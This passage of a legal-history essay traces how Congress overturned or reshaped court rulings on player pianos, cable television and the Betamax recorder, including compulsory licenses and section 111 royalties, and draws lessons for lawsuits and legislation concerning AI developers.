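# When new industries overturned court constraints through legislation, and what this predicts for AI

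## What does it mean for a legislature to overturn a court's limit on an industry?

A legislative override is a statute or voter-approved ballot measure that changes or cancels a rule a court has applied. Overrides are an ordinary part of American law, since legislatures can usually rewrite the law that judges apply. A company that loses a lawsuit may therefore appeal to a higher court or ask the legislature for a different rule. New industries have often turned to legislatures, and so have the older industries they threatened. In the United States, the record for new technologies runs from the player pianos of the 1900s to the ride-hailing apps of the 2020s.

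That record matters for artificial intelligence because people who want to restrain AI companies disagree about how much courts can do. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main check on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Training and releasing such a model creates risks for other people, including the risk that it helps terrorists who want a bioweapon, and the developer does not bear those costs unless its victims can sue. Writing in Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave lawsuits a smaller role, filling gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan (2026) has since argued that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, partly because society depends on the developers to discover the risks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is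 more hopeful about ordinary negligence claims. She told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that a court can find fault without seeing inside a model, just as it can when a self-driving car runs a red light.

All of these hopes assume that a court ruling will last, but many people expect Congress to have the last word. After two early rulings on AI training, Angela Luna of the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, wrote that the courts' inconclusive answers would require Congress to weigh in. Ball (2025) proposes protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they submit to private certification. But Axios (2026) reported from a Washington round table that judges are becoming the main deciders on AI and copyright because Congress moves slowly. The Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, called Congress too dysfunctional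 to pass even a well-designed licensing scheme.

### Three kinds of ruling

Whether a legislature can overturn a ruling depends on the law the court applied. Often that law is a statute, which the legislature can amend. In 1908, for example, the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a "copy" of a song under the copyright statute, which Congress was free to change. Fair use, the copyright defense that permits some unlicensed copying and that judges weigh case by case on four factors, is also statutory. Congress could therefore make training an AI model on copyrighted books lawful or unlawful, whatever the courts had held before.

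Other rulings apply law that judges built up over centuries, such as the rules on negligence and nuisance. Most claims that an AI system has injured someone would fall under this kind of law. A state legislature can change its state's judge-made law, and Congress can displace state law entirely in the areas the Constitution allows it to regulate.

Ordinary legislation, however, cannot reverse a court's ruling on the Constitution. That takes a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or a later court that overrules the decision. The classic example is *United States v. Klein* (1872). During the Civil War the government had seized and sold a Southerner's cotton. The president had pardoned the owner, who was entitled to the proceeds because the courts treated a pardon as proof of loyalty. Congress then passed a law that made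 the pardon proof of disloyalty and told the courts to dismiss such claims. The Supreme Court refused to do so because the pardon power belongs to the president, and Congress had no authority to change what a pardon does.

When Congress "overrides" a constitutional ruling, it tries again with a different law, and the ruling itself stands. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides* summarizes a paper by Ryan Emenaker, who found that Congress had "overridden" 12 of the 41 decisions in which the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Rehnquist struck down federal laws. That is 29%, against under 10% for rulings on the meaning of statutes, but "override" has a different meaning for those rulings, so the higher rate doesn't show that Congress overturned constitutional rulings more often.

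Relatively few limits on private companies come from the third kind of ruling. The Constitution mostly binds governments, and when it comes up in a dispute about a new industry, the company is usually invoking it to challenge a regulation. Legislatures have had the power to change most of the limits that courts have imposed on private industries.

### What courts impose, and what legislatures give

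A court limit is a ruling, order, damages award or court-approved decree that restricts what a company may do or makes it pay. The simplest is a ruling that a practice is unlawful, which binds the parties and warns others in the industry. An award of damages makes a company pay for past conduct. A jury awarded record companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox for its subscribers' file sharing, though an appeals court later threw out the sum. An injunction orders a party to do or stop doing something. In 1852, for example, the Supreme Court ordered the owners of a bridge over the Ohio River to raise it or take it down. A consent decree is a settlement that a court approves, supervises and can enforce, such as the one AT&T accepted in 1982, which broke up its telephone monopoly. Judges can also refuse a settlement. Samuelson recounts how a court rejected a deal that would have let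 Google sell access to every book whose owner had not opted out, with 63% of the revenue going to rights holders.

Legislatures have more tools than courts do, and several of them come with a bill attached:

- An exemption makes the disputed conduct lawful. Congress exempted noncommercial home taping of music in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and in exchange created a levy to compensate copyright owners.
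- A compulsory license is a legal right to use a protected work without the owner's permission, at a price set by law or by a tribunal. Cable and satellite companies have one for retransmitting broadcast television.
- A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Since 1998 online services have had one for their users' copyright infringement, provided that, among other things, they take material down when a copyright owner notifies them.
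- A liability shield bars or caps lawsuits against a class of defendants. The plan that Ball proposes would bar tort suits over customers' misuse of a certified developer's model. Because developers would have to opt in, it is partly a safe harbor as well.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, according to Bracewell (2026), a law firm, the Supreme Court held that the federal pesticide statute displaces state claims that a maker failed to warn of cancer, where those claims contradict the federal regulator's own finding on the risk.
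- Congress can also ratify a single project by name, which it did for a gas pipeline in 2023.

### How a statute reaches a live dispute

A new statute can govern what companies do from then on. Its effect on a lawsuit already under way depends on how far the case has progressed and what the court has ordered.

Congress can change the law that will decide a case while the case is pending. The leading example is a dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest, where environmental groups argued that federal agencies were protecting the northern spotted owl too little, and timber groups argued that the restrictions were ruining them. Congress responded with harvesting rules for the disputed forests. Blumm's *Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court* describes the measure as an appropriations rider (a provision attached to a spending bill) that authorized sales only for fiscal year 1990. The rider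 listed the pending lawsuits by name and number and provided that following the new rules would satisfy the old environmental statutes at issue. An appeals court saw this as Congress deciding the cases itself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), reasoning that Congress had replaced the legal standard and that judges could still decide whether a given sale met the new one.

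The Supreme Court went further in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). More than 1,000 victims of Iranian-sponsored terrorism had unpaid judgments against Iran and were trying to collect about $1.75 billion in bonds that they traced to its central bank. Congress passed a statute that made those bonds available to them and identified the bonds by the docket number of their case. The Court upheld the statute, holding that Congress may change the law for pending cases even when the change settles the outcome. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought this was no different from a law declaring that one side wins.

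*Klein* now bars Congress only from telling a court how to rule under a law it has left unchanged. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congress's Power over Court Decisions* (2024), found no later law on the courts' jurisdiction that had been struck down under the precise rule in *Klein*. Other constitutional limits listed in the *Bank Markazi* opinion may matter more to a private plaintiff, including the ban on taking property without compensation and the guarantee of due process. Authors or accident victims whose claims Congress had wiped out would probably rely on those two, though they might not win.

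The Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas line from West Virginia to Virginia, shows how quickly this power can work. Its opponents had persuaded a federal appeals court to cancel one permit after another. On June 3, 2023, President Biden signed a budget law with a section that approved every federal permit the pipeline needed and removed the courts' power to review them, including in pending lawsuits. The appeals court halted work under the permits anyway in July. The Supreme Court lifted the halt on July 27 without giving reasons, and the appeals court then dismissed the cases. Judge Gregory agreed that current law required the dismissal but warned in a separate opinion that Congress would have found a way to judge particular cases by legislation. The pipeline's opponents were challenging government permits, not asking the company for money, so the case is a closer guide to a regulatory dispute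 than to an author's or an injured person's suit against an AI developer.

Injunctions can be changed even after appeals are over, because they continue to govern future conduct. Soon after the 1852 order against the bridge over the Ohio, Congress declared the bridge lawful at its existing height. When a storm later destroyed it, Pennsylvania sued to stop the owners from rebuilding. The Supreme Court held that the old order could not be enforced, because the bridge was no longer an unlawful obstruction. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Court applied the same reasoning to a long-running order about conditions in an Indiana prison. A 1996 statute let prison officials ask a judge to end such orders, and automatically suspended an order if the judge had not ruled within 30 days, or 90 for good cause. The Court upheld the suspension. Under the statute, a judge could keep any part of an order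 that was still necessary to correct a continuing violation of a federal right.

Congress cannot reopen a suit for money damages once the judgment is final. In June 1991 the Supreme Court set a short deadline for certain securities-fraud suits, and in August a trial court dismissed one such suit because the plaintiffs had filed too late. They did not appeal. In December Congress ordered courts to reinstate suits like theirs. The Supreme Court struck that order down in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, Inc.* (1995), reasoning that the judicial power is a power to decide cases, not merely to give opinions on them. The justices knew of no earlier attempt by Congress to set aside a final federal judgment in this way. The order was invalid even though it covered a whole class of suits and Congress might have had good reasons for it. The judgment in *Plaut* favored the defendants, but the same principle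 protects a plaintiff who has won damages. State legislatures work under their own constitutions, but state courts were already refusing to let them cancel final judgments in 1818.

A judgment is final only when the appeals are finished or the time to appeal has run out. Until then, an appeals court must apply a new retroactive law, even if that means reversing a verdict that was correct when the jury gave it. So a company with a large award against it has a reason to keep appealing, even if it expects to lose, if it thinks a favorable retroactive law may pass. A company that settles gives up that chance. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, and once the court's approval is final, no statute on AI training can reopen the judgment to recover the money.

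### Four questions to ask of each case

Overrides take many forms, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: who won in court, who sought the statute, what the statute gave and took away, and how long the court's rule lasted, from the decision that established it to the day the statute took effect.

The pipeline's opponents won in court. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia had pushed for the statute, and the company defended it in court. The statute gave the company all its federal permits, ended most lawsuits over them, and required nothing in return. The court's limits had lasted about five years, starting with the first cancelled permit in 2018. The statute lifted them only for this project, and the environmental laws behind them still apply to every other pipeline, which a simple count of overrides would miss.

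The most important question about an override is who won in court, because legislatures have overturned rulings both for and against new industries. Online services and generic drug makers lost in court and got relief from Congress, which fits the usual account of a new industry buying its way out of a ruling. Player piano makers and cable television companies won in court, but the owners of the music and programs then persuaded Congress to make the new industries pay. Only the online services and generic drug cases are evidence that an industry can escape a court's limit. The other two show that an industry can lose a court victory in the legislature, which may be the more pressing worry for AI companies that have won early rulings on fair use.

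Some statutes grant legal relief and impose new burdens at the same time. The 1998 law that gave online services their safe harbor also gave the copyright industries broad new rules against tampering with digital locks. The 1992 home-taping law freed people to make copies but charged a levy for it. Portable music players were soon exempt from the levy because computer companies had lobbied to keep hard drives out of the law.

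## Why did player pianos and cable television win in court and still have to pay?

Player piano makers and early cable television companies both built businesses on other people's copyrighted work without paying for it. Both industries won in the Supreme Court. Congress then passed statutes that ended this free use but also gave each industry a compulsory license, which it had not won in court.

### A roll that nobody could read

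A player piano plays from a roll of perforated paper. As each hole passes over a bar, it lets in air that sounds a note. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made 1 to 1.5 million rolls. A roll maker could mark out the holes from a printed score, copy a competitor's roll, or record a performance with a device attached to the piano. Many roll makers paid nothing to the composer or to the publisher who owned the copyright.

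The publisher White-Smith owned two songs by Adam Geibel and sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and rolls of both songs. The copyright statute gave the owner of a musical work the sole right of "copying" it, so the case depended on whether a roll was a copy. White-Smith's lawyer argued that a composer's real creation is the order of the notes, which the roll preserved exactly.

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo without a dissent. Justice Day adopted an expert witness's definition of a copy of a musical work as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation." The rest of the statute also treated a copy as something a person could look at. Composers had to deposit two copies with the Library of Congress and put a notice on some visible part of the music, and infringers had to forfeit every sheet.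 According to most of the testimony, even the people who made piano rolls could not read them as music. Day added that White-Smith's theory would also have outlawed music boxes, which had existed for as long as the copyright statutes and which he doubted Congress had meant to suppress.

Day also relied on the fact that courts had ruled the same way since 1888 and Congress had amended the copyright law several times without correcting them. He conceded that the roll makers were using compositions without paying for them, but thought this was a problem for the legislature.

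Justice Holmes voted with the others only because of those earlier decisions. He thought a musical composition is an arrangement of sounds, and anything that mechanically reproduces that arrangement ought to count as a copy. If the statute was too narrow for that, he wrote, Congress ought to widen it, unless other policy considerations weighed against doing so.

Congress was working on a statute before the Court ruled, according to a study by the Cornell law professor Harry Henn, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). In June 1906, twenty months before the ruling, the House and Senate committees in charge of copyright held joint hearings on a bill to give composers control over mechanical reproduction. The bandleader John Philip Sousa and the composer Victor Herbert complained that makers of rolls and records were taking their work without paying. After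 a second round of hearings that December, the Senate committee endorsed the bill and the House committee rejected it, mainly because opponents wanted to wait for the Supreme Court. Both committees then waited for the decision, which removed the best argument for delay, and resumed hearings a month later.

### Aeolian and the two-cent license

The Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos and rolls, had paid for White-Smith's lawsuit. According to the legal history blog Mostly IP History (*Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing*, 2018), Aeolian signed contracts in 1902 with many of the major music publishers. The House committee later reported that more than 80 leading publishers had signed. Each gave Aeolian the mechanical rights to all the music it owned or might acquire, in case a court decided that such rights existed, and Aeolian promised in return to bring a test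 case. In a pamphlet written on Aeolian's behalf, the lawyer Nathan Burkan put the cost of the litigation at $50,000. A second set of contracts covered the possibility that Congress would create the rights instead.

If the publishers had won, Aeolian could have refused its competitors the songs that customers wanted. Many of those competitors came to the 1906 hearings to say so. Burkan replied that the contracts did not cover all popular music and did not cover phonograph records at all. White-Smith's treasurer, Walter Bacon, thought the instrument makers had greatly exaggerated the danger, though he also complained that Aeolian ignored his pleas to come and answer the charge. In Mostly IP History's reading, Burkan all but admitted in his pamphlet that Aeolian would dominate the market for rolls. About ten years later, after an antitrust investigation, the Federal Trade Commission ordered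 the company to stop some of its business practices. The committee had reason to worry, though the order does not prove that Aeolian could have monopolized songs.

Aeolian's rivals proposed the solution. At the 1906 hearings, John J. O'Connell, one of Apollo's lawyers, spoke for several New York player piano makers. He said his clients did not object to paying composers, as long as every manufacturer could pay to use the music. After the ruling, Senator Reed Smoot asked the interested groups to agree on a bill among themselves. The songwriters, piano makers and phonograph companies all accepted a universal royalty. The songwriters and piano makers also accepted a flat rate of two cents, but the phonograph companies thought this was too high for cheap records.

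Some music publishers objected, and the session ended in June 1908 without a bill. Over the following months, members of Congress proposed many variations. One bill required royalty stamps on every roll, another required a weekly public list of contracts, and several set the royalty at 5% or 10% of the price. The committee chose a flat two cents, then about 5% of the manufacturer's price. The House passed the bill, the Senate rushed it through in a night session on March 3, 1909, and the president signed it the next day.

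The 1909 Act gave composers a new right to control mechanical reproduction, subject to a compulsory license. A composer could refuse to let anyone make a roll or record of a song, but once one company had permission, any other company could make its own version by paying two cents for each roll or record it manufactured. Manufacturers had to report their output under oath each month if the copyright owner asked, and if they failed to pay, a court could add up to three times the unpaid royalty. Because of the compulsory license, publishers could no longer sell one company an exclusive right to a song, and Aeolian's contracts lost most of their value.

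The license covered the song but not another company's work on it. In Aeolian's suit against the Royal Music Roll Company, which the hobbyist archive Mechanical Music Digest reprints, a federal judge in New York held that a competitor could not duplicate Aeolian's rolls and had to make its own.

For new songs, the rule in *White-Smith* lasted 16 months, until the statute took effect on July 1, 1909. It lasted much longer for older songs, because the new right applied only to music published and copyrighted after that day. Later courts held that renewing an old copyright did not add the new right, so roll makers could go on using "Kentucky Babe" without paying.

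### What happened to the two cents

Two cents was a reasonable price in 1909, by the songwriters' own account. It became low because Congress wrote the sum into the statute and did not change it until the 1976 Copyright Act took effect in 1978.

The official US consumer price index, which begins in 1913, averaged 9.9 that year and 65.2 in 1978, so prices rose about 6.6-fold. The two-cent royalty lost about 85% of its value over that period, and would have had to rise to about 13 cents to keep up.

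Figures in two histories of the music business allow a rough check that starts slightly earlier. Mostly IP History equates Aeolian's $50,000 with more than $1.2 million in 2018, a multiple of at least 24. *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (Rosenblatt and Singer, 2026) equates the record industry's 1978 revenue of $2.4 billion with almost $12 billion today, a multiple of just under five. Dividing the first multiple by the second implies that prices rose at least 4.8-fold between 1906 and 1978, so the dollar lost at least 79% of its purchasing power.

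The 5% and 10% royalties in the rejected bills would have risen automatically with the price of records. The flat rate also worked as a ceiling, because no record company had a reason to pay a publisher more than the license cost. In 1978 the rate rose to 2.75 cents, or half a cent per minute for longer songs, and a tribunal took over revising it. A panel of judges called the Copyright Royalty Board now does this work and adjusts the rate for the cost of living. The license, which was created out of fear of Aeolian, is still in force more than a century later.

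It is harder to say how much the rolls had cost publishers before 1909. *White-Smith* concerned sheet music, and *Music tells us of things we have not seen*, a study of the testimony, reports that piano rolls increased demand for it. If so, publishers were complaining less about lost sales than about having no share of a profitable new business. Program owners had a similar complaint about cable television sixty years later.

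### Cable television wins twice

Cable began as a service for towns where hills or distance blocked television signals. An operator put up a tall antenna, ran wires from it to people's homes and charged a flat monthly fee. The Fortnightly Corporation did this in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia, where it relayed five broadcast stations. The Supreme Court later noted that Fortnightly edited nothing, produced no programs and charged customers the same amount however much they watched. United Artists had licensed films to all five stations, but the licenses did not allow cable companies to carry them, and some expressly forbade it. United Artists sued, and the lower courts found infringement.

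The law in force was still the 1909 Act, which gave owners the exclusive right to "perform" many kinds of work in public. In 1909 that meant a show in front of an audience. In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a cable company was more like a viewer, who does not perform, than a broadcaster, who does. A householder who put an antenna on a hill and ran a wire down to the living room would not be performing the programs, and a cable company did the same thing for many households.

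That reasoning was easiest to accept where cable improved reception of more or less local stations, but cable companies were also bringing in signals from cities hundreds of miles away. In a suit begun in 1964, CBS and other program owners challenged five systems run by a company called Teleprompter. Its system in Farmington, New Mexico, carried a Los Angeles station although 113 other stations were as close or closer. A federal appeals court held that importing a distant signal was a performance but improving reception of a nearby one was not.

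The Supreme Court rejected the distinction by six votes to three in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974). It held that distance made no difference, because the broadcaster had already released the program to the public and the cable company only carried it further. The program owners also argued that they earned much of their money by selling reruns city by city, and that a rerun was worth less where residents had already seen the show on cable. The majority answered that advertisers pay according to audience size, so a larger audience would bring larger fees to the original station and, through it, to the owner.

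The record gave that answer little support. The appeals court had found no evidence that a local advertiser would pay more to reach viewers in a distant town, and thought common sense pointed the other way. The majority replied that proof of harm would matter little, because the only question was whether cable "performed" the programs. *Teleprompter* therefore held that a 1909 statute did not reach cable and that any lasting solution had to come from Congress, without establishing that cable was harmless to program owners.

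### The FCC's limits and the bargain over section 111

Congress had been trying to find a solution for years. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1966) held separate hearings on cable two years before *Fortnightly*, because the acting chairman thought the issue could not wait for the general revision of copyright law. In 1968 a solution looked so close that the solicitor general, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, at first suggested the justices hold off. Congress took another eight years to reach one. The Court blamed the delay on the "diversity and delicacy of the interests" involved.

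Cable companies also gained less from their copyright victories than it seemed, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, could still restrict them. The FCC worried that imported signals would draw viewers away from local stations. A week before *Fortnightly*, the Supreme Court confirmed that the FCC had authority over cable. In December 1968 the FCC proposed strict new limits on distant signals. While it considered them, it largely stopped cable companies from importing these signals into the big cities, where most of the customers lived, even though copyright law allowed the companies to carry them free. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld a further FCC rule that required larger cable systems to produce some of their own programs.

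This gave cable companies a reason to bargain. In November 1971, under pressure from the White House, cable companies, broadcasters and program owners accepted a compromise. Cable companies could bring a limited number of distant signals into the cities, with some protection for local stations that had bought exclusive rights to a show. In return, the cable industry would support a copyright law requiring it to pay royalties through a compulsory license. The FCC put its part into effect in 1972, but the parties disputed the royalty until the 1976 Copyright Act settled it.

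The Act first overturned cable's court victories. *The Big Picture* (2014), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the new definition of "perform" included showing a program's images or making its sounds audible. Anyone who relayed a program to the public, including a cable company, now performed it. The change took effect on January 1, 1978, nine and a half years after *Fortnightly* and less than four years after *Teleprompter*.

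Section 111 of the same Act then gave cable its compulsory license. A system may relay every program on a broadcast signal without asking the owners, if it leaves the programs and advertisements unaltered and pays a royalty twice a year. Small systems pay a simple low fee. For a larger system the calculation has three steps:

1. The system adds up its gross receipts for the half year. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Statements of Account covering compulsory licenses for secondary transmissions by cable systems*, that means the full fee for any package that includes broadcast channels.
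2. It counts its distant signals. An independent station from outside the area counts as one unit. A distant affiliate of a national network counts as only a quarter, because national advertisers already pay for viewers everywhere.
3. It multiplies its receipts by a percentage that grows with the number of units. From 2005, under the federal regulation *Royalty fee for compulsory license for secondary transmission by cable systems*, the rate was 1.013% for the first unit and 0.668% for each of the next three.

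Suppose a cable system took in $10 million in half a year and carried two distant independent stations and one distant network affiliate, which counted as 2.25 units. It owed 1.013% of its receipts for the first unit and a total of 0.835% for the remaining 1.25, which came to 1.848%, or $184,800. A system with no distant signals still owed a minimum fee of 1.013%. Slightly higher rates took effect in 2015. The Copyright Office invests the money in Treasury securities until it can pay the program owners their shares, according to the Federal Register (2024).

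Because this royalty is a percentage, inflation did not erode it as it had eroded the two-cent royalty. It was also open to revision, and the parties were soon fighting over it again. *Copyright Law and Practice* (Patry, 1994) describes cable as a persistent issue. Congress held new hearings on it in June 1977, before the license had even begun, and in 1982 a cable reform bill passed the House and died in the Senate. The FCC had meanwhile dropped its limits on distant signals. In response, the tribunal that then set the royalties imposed a rate of 3.75% of receipts for each signal that the old rules would have kept out, more than five times the original rate of 0.675% for the first unit.

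In 1992 Congress took back part of the access it had given cable systems. The license covered the programs, which belonged mostly to studios and sports leagues, and the local station that assembled and transmitted them had no claim of its own when a cable system carried it. Broadcasters persuaded Congress to create one over the cable industry's opposition and President Bush's veto. Under that year's Cable Act, a commercial station chooses every three years whether to require the local cable system to carry it free of charge, which suits a weak station, or to forbid the system to carry it without permission, which suits a popular one. The second option is called retransmission consent.

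At first the large cable companies refused to pay cash, so networks settled for space on the cable systems for their new channels, such as ESPN2. The cable companies later paid cash, and local stations now collect billions of dollars a year. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) was also still collecting the section 111 license royalty this year.

### What the court victories were worth

The player piano and cable industries agreed to pay because they could not rely on the free use they had won in court. The smaller roll makers expected Congress to give composers some kind of right, and their great fear was that Aeolian would end up owning it. The cable companies had won free use of signals that the FCC would not let them import. Congress gave both industries guaranteed access at a set price, which they preferred to a free right that might disappear or that they could not use.

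Winning in court probably improved the terms both industries got from Congress. In 1908 some people doubted whether the Constitution allowed Congress to force owners to license their music at an arbitrary price. O'Connell and Arthur Steuart, who chaired the American Bar Association's copyright committee, answered that Congress could attach conditions to the new right it was creating, since it was taking nothing away. They could say this only because Apollo had won. If the Supreme Court had found that rolls infringed, a compulsory license would have reduced a right that publishers already held, and they could have argued that Congress was taking their property. Cable companies had the same advantage in the 1970s, because without a statute the program owners would have kept receiving nothing. People who now propose a compulsory license for AI training would be negotiating from a similar starting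 point if developers keep winning on fair use.

The court rulings had less influence on when Congress acted. In 1908 the main groups agreed on a royalty within weeks of the hearings, and Congress legislated the next year. The cable interests didn't settle their terms until 1976, and *Fortnightly* stood until they did. This suggests that a court's rule lasts until the affected industries agree on a replacement, at least in copyright, where Congress has usually left them to work it out.

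### Litman's account: bargains among those present

Jessica Litman, a copyright scholar at the University of Michigan, centers her history of copyright law on Congress's habit of relying on the affected industries to negotiate the text. In *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*, Litman (1989) writes that Congress did this because it found the subject too technical to handle alone. The librarian of Congress called the first such conferences in 1905, and the 1976 Act came out of 21 years of similar talks. Legislation stalls when the talks do. In 1988, for example, a House subcommittee repeatedly scheduled and canceled a drafting session on satellite television until the television networks and the satellite companies reached a deal.

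In 1909 the negotiators gave each kind of work its own short list of rights. In 1976 they gave owners broad rights that would cover future technology, and each group of users in the negotiations got a narrow exception fitted to its own business, such as Section 111 for cable. In Litman's view, both statutes aged badly for the same reason. Their specific provisions went out of date as technology changed, and the law obstructed businesses that had not taken part in the negotiations, often because they did not yet exist.

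The objection to legislating like this is that it can hurt people who have no part in the negotiations. The 1909 Act paid composers when a company recorded their songs but gave the singers and musicians on the records no copyright at all. Rosenblatt and Singer count 71 years between the phonograph's arrival as a mass medium in 1901 and the first federal copyright in sound recordings in 1972. By the time performers and record companies pressed for one, songwriters and publishers did not want to share their income, and radio stations and jukebox makers did not want to pay a second fee. Cable viewers were also absent from the negotiations. In *Teleprompter*, the Court cited some critics who thought that a copyright fee would make viewers pay twice for the same program, once in the price of the advertised goods and again in the cable bill.

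Absence also hurt Aeolian, which was strong and wealthy. It was the best-informed company in the music-roll business and had paid for the lawsuit that framed the issue, but it sent nobody to the 1906 hearings. Its competitors attended and got a license that made Aeolian's contracts nearly worthless.

Peter Menell of Berkeley gives the process more credit than Litman does. At the *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium* in April 2026, he argued that the 1976 Act came from careful balancing and was not controlled by powerful interest groups. He said that cable operators "did pretty well", as did radio stations, libraries and jukebox makers. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who posted notes on the symposium on her blog, thought this was Litman's own account in kinder words, since the balance included only the groups that took part. Menell and Litman differ less on the facts than on how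 much the absent groups matter. Menell seems right about cable operators, who got access to every broadcast program for about 1% of their receipts. Litman's account better explains the case of Aereo, a later start-up that sent broadcasts to its customers over the internet. Aereo lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 under the definition of "perform" that Congress had written with cable in mind.

At the symposium, Litman also warned the groups that do take part in negotiations that the negotiators of the 1976 Act had made assumptions about how they would treat one another, and nothing in the law enforced them. Authors accepted a long wait and a complicated procedure because they understood that they could eventually reclaim rights they had sold. When songwriters tried to do so, their publishers claimed the right to keep collecting royalties on existing versions of the songs, and the Supreme Court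 agreed.

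## Did Congress rescue the video recorder?

Player piano makers and cable companies won in court, but Congress then required them to pay copyright holders. The makers of home video recorders lost in a federal appeals court in 1981 and asked Congress to undo the ruling. Congress debated for more than two years and passed nothing. In January 1984 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by one vote.

### Sony wins, loses and wins again

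Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in November 1975. The machine had its own tuner and a timer, so its owner could tape a program while out or watching another channel. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued in 1976. They claimed that viewers who taped their programs were infringing copyright and that Sony was liable for supplying the machine, a theory called contributory infringement. They asked for damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against making and selling the recorder, but sought nothing from viewers. The one viewer they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their own law firm, as the Supreme Court noted in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

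Both sides surveyed Betamax owners in 1978 and found that most mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", or recording a program, watching it once and erasing it. In the studios' own survey, about 75% of owners did this at least half the time. Many had also built up libraries of tapes.

After a five-week trial, the district court ruled for Sony in 1979. It held that taping free broadcasts at home was fair use because the copying was private and noncommercial and the studios admitted that it had not harmed them so far. The court added that even if viewers were infringing, Sony was no more responsible than the maker of a typewriter or a camera. Only about 1% of American homes had a video recorder in 1980.

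The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on October 19, 1981. It held that fair use protects "productive" copying, such as copying for criticism or teaching, but not taping a show merely to watch it. It found Sony liable because nearly all television programs were under copyright and the recorder's main purpose was to copy them. The appeals court told the trial court to choose a remedy and suggested a continuing royalty instead of a ban. By then Americans owned about 3 million recorders, according to *Copyright Law* (Wallace 1984), a briefing for Congress. That was enough for fewer than 4% of households.

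The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in June 1982, heard argument twice, and ruled for Sony on January 17, 1984. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, someone who sells an ordinary product with lawful uses is not liable when buyers use it to infringe a patent, because otherwise the patent owner would control the sale of things he had not invented. Likewise, Stevens wrote, the seller of a copying machine is not liable if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

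Justice Stevens did not say how much noninfringing use is substantial, because he thought time-shifting was plainly enough. Many program owners did not object to it. Universal and Disney together supplied well under 10% of television programming, and officials of the major sports leagues testified that they did not mind viewers taping their games. A public station in Los Angeles allowed at least some taping of 62 of the 107 programs in its guide. Fred Rogers, who made the children's show *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, called taping a service to families. The majority also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the owner objected. Because the copying was noncommercial, the studios had to show that it was likely to harm them, and their own experts had conceded that time-shifting would do little damage if viewers did not build libraries of tapes.

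Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought that fair use existed to help people create new works and did not cover copying whole entertainment programs to watch later. The recorder had created a market of people willing to pay to see a show at another time, and in his view the studios were harmed because Sony kept all the money from it. He also accused the majority of letting its fear of a ban decide whether Sony was liable, when a court could have ordered a royalty and let sales continue, as Austria and West Germany did by statute. He would have sent the case back to find out how much home taping was infringing.

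The majority's test is still law, although the Court later made companies liable if they encourage infringement. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the test should protect the makers of generative AI from most claims over what their customers produce.

### Bills to exempt taping and bills to charge for it

Two days after the Ninth Circuit ruled, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris introduced bills to legalize private, noncommercial videotaping. Representative Duncan's version was two pages long and, according to a column in the New York Law Journal, was meant only to reverse the decision. Manufacturers, retailers and their allies formed the Home Recording Rights Coalition and began a large grassroots campaign for an exemption. An unsigned 1982 lobbying sheet, now in the Reagan Library's *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (2)*, gave the number of cosponsors as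 nine in the Senate and more than 60 in the House.

The studios' allies replied in December with an amendment from Senator Charles Mathias. It also exempted viewers but required manufacturers and importers to pay a royalty on every recorder and blank tape, at a rate set by the tribunal that already set cable television's royalties. Representative Don Edwards sponsored a House version. In March 1982 the sponsors extended the plan to audio taping, which brought in the record companies. Edwards's bill would also have let studios forbid shops to rent out their cassettes.

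Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America, testified for Edwards's bill on April 12, 1982. The bill would have legalized home taping and charged for it. Valenti called it a compromise, and said that an exemption without payment would take the studios' property in violation of the Fifth Amendment. He told a House subcommittee that the recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone." He predicted that studios would invest less in good programs and that people who could not afford a recorder would suffer. *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony* (Schoen) describes this as an argument for making the recorder illegal, but it was the studios' lawsuit, not the bill, that asked for a ban on sales.

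Charles Ferris, a lawyer for the coalition, answered that taping did not harm copyright owners and gave the public more access to their work. The chairman of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson testified that most viewers would not bother to cut out the commercials, so advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped. The economist Nina Cornell warned that collecting and dividing the royalties would require a costly new program at an agency that ran its existing programs badly.

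Both sides wanted to exempt viewers, so they disagreed only about money. Wallace reports that legislators and lobbyists on both sides expected some bill to pass by the end of 1982. Three things seem to have prevented it.

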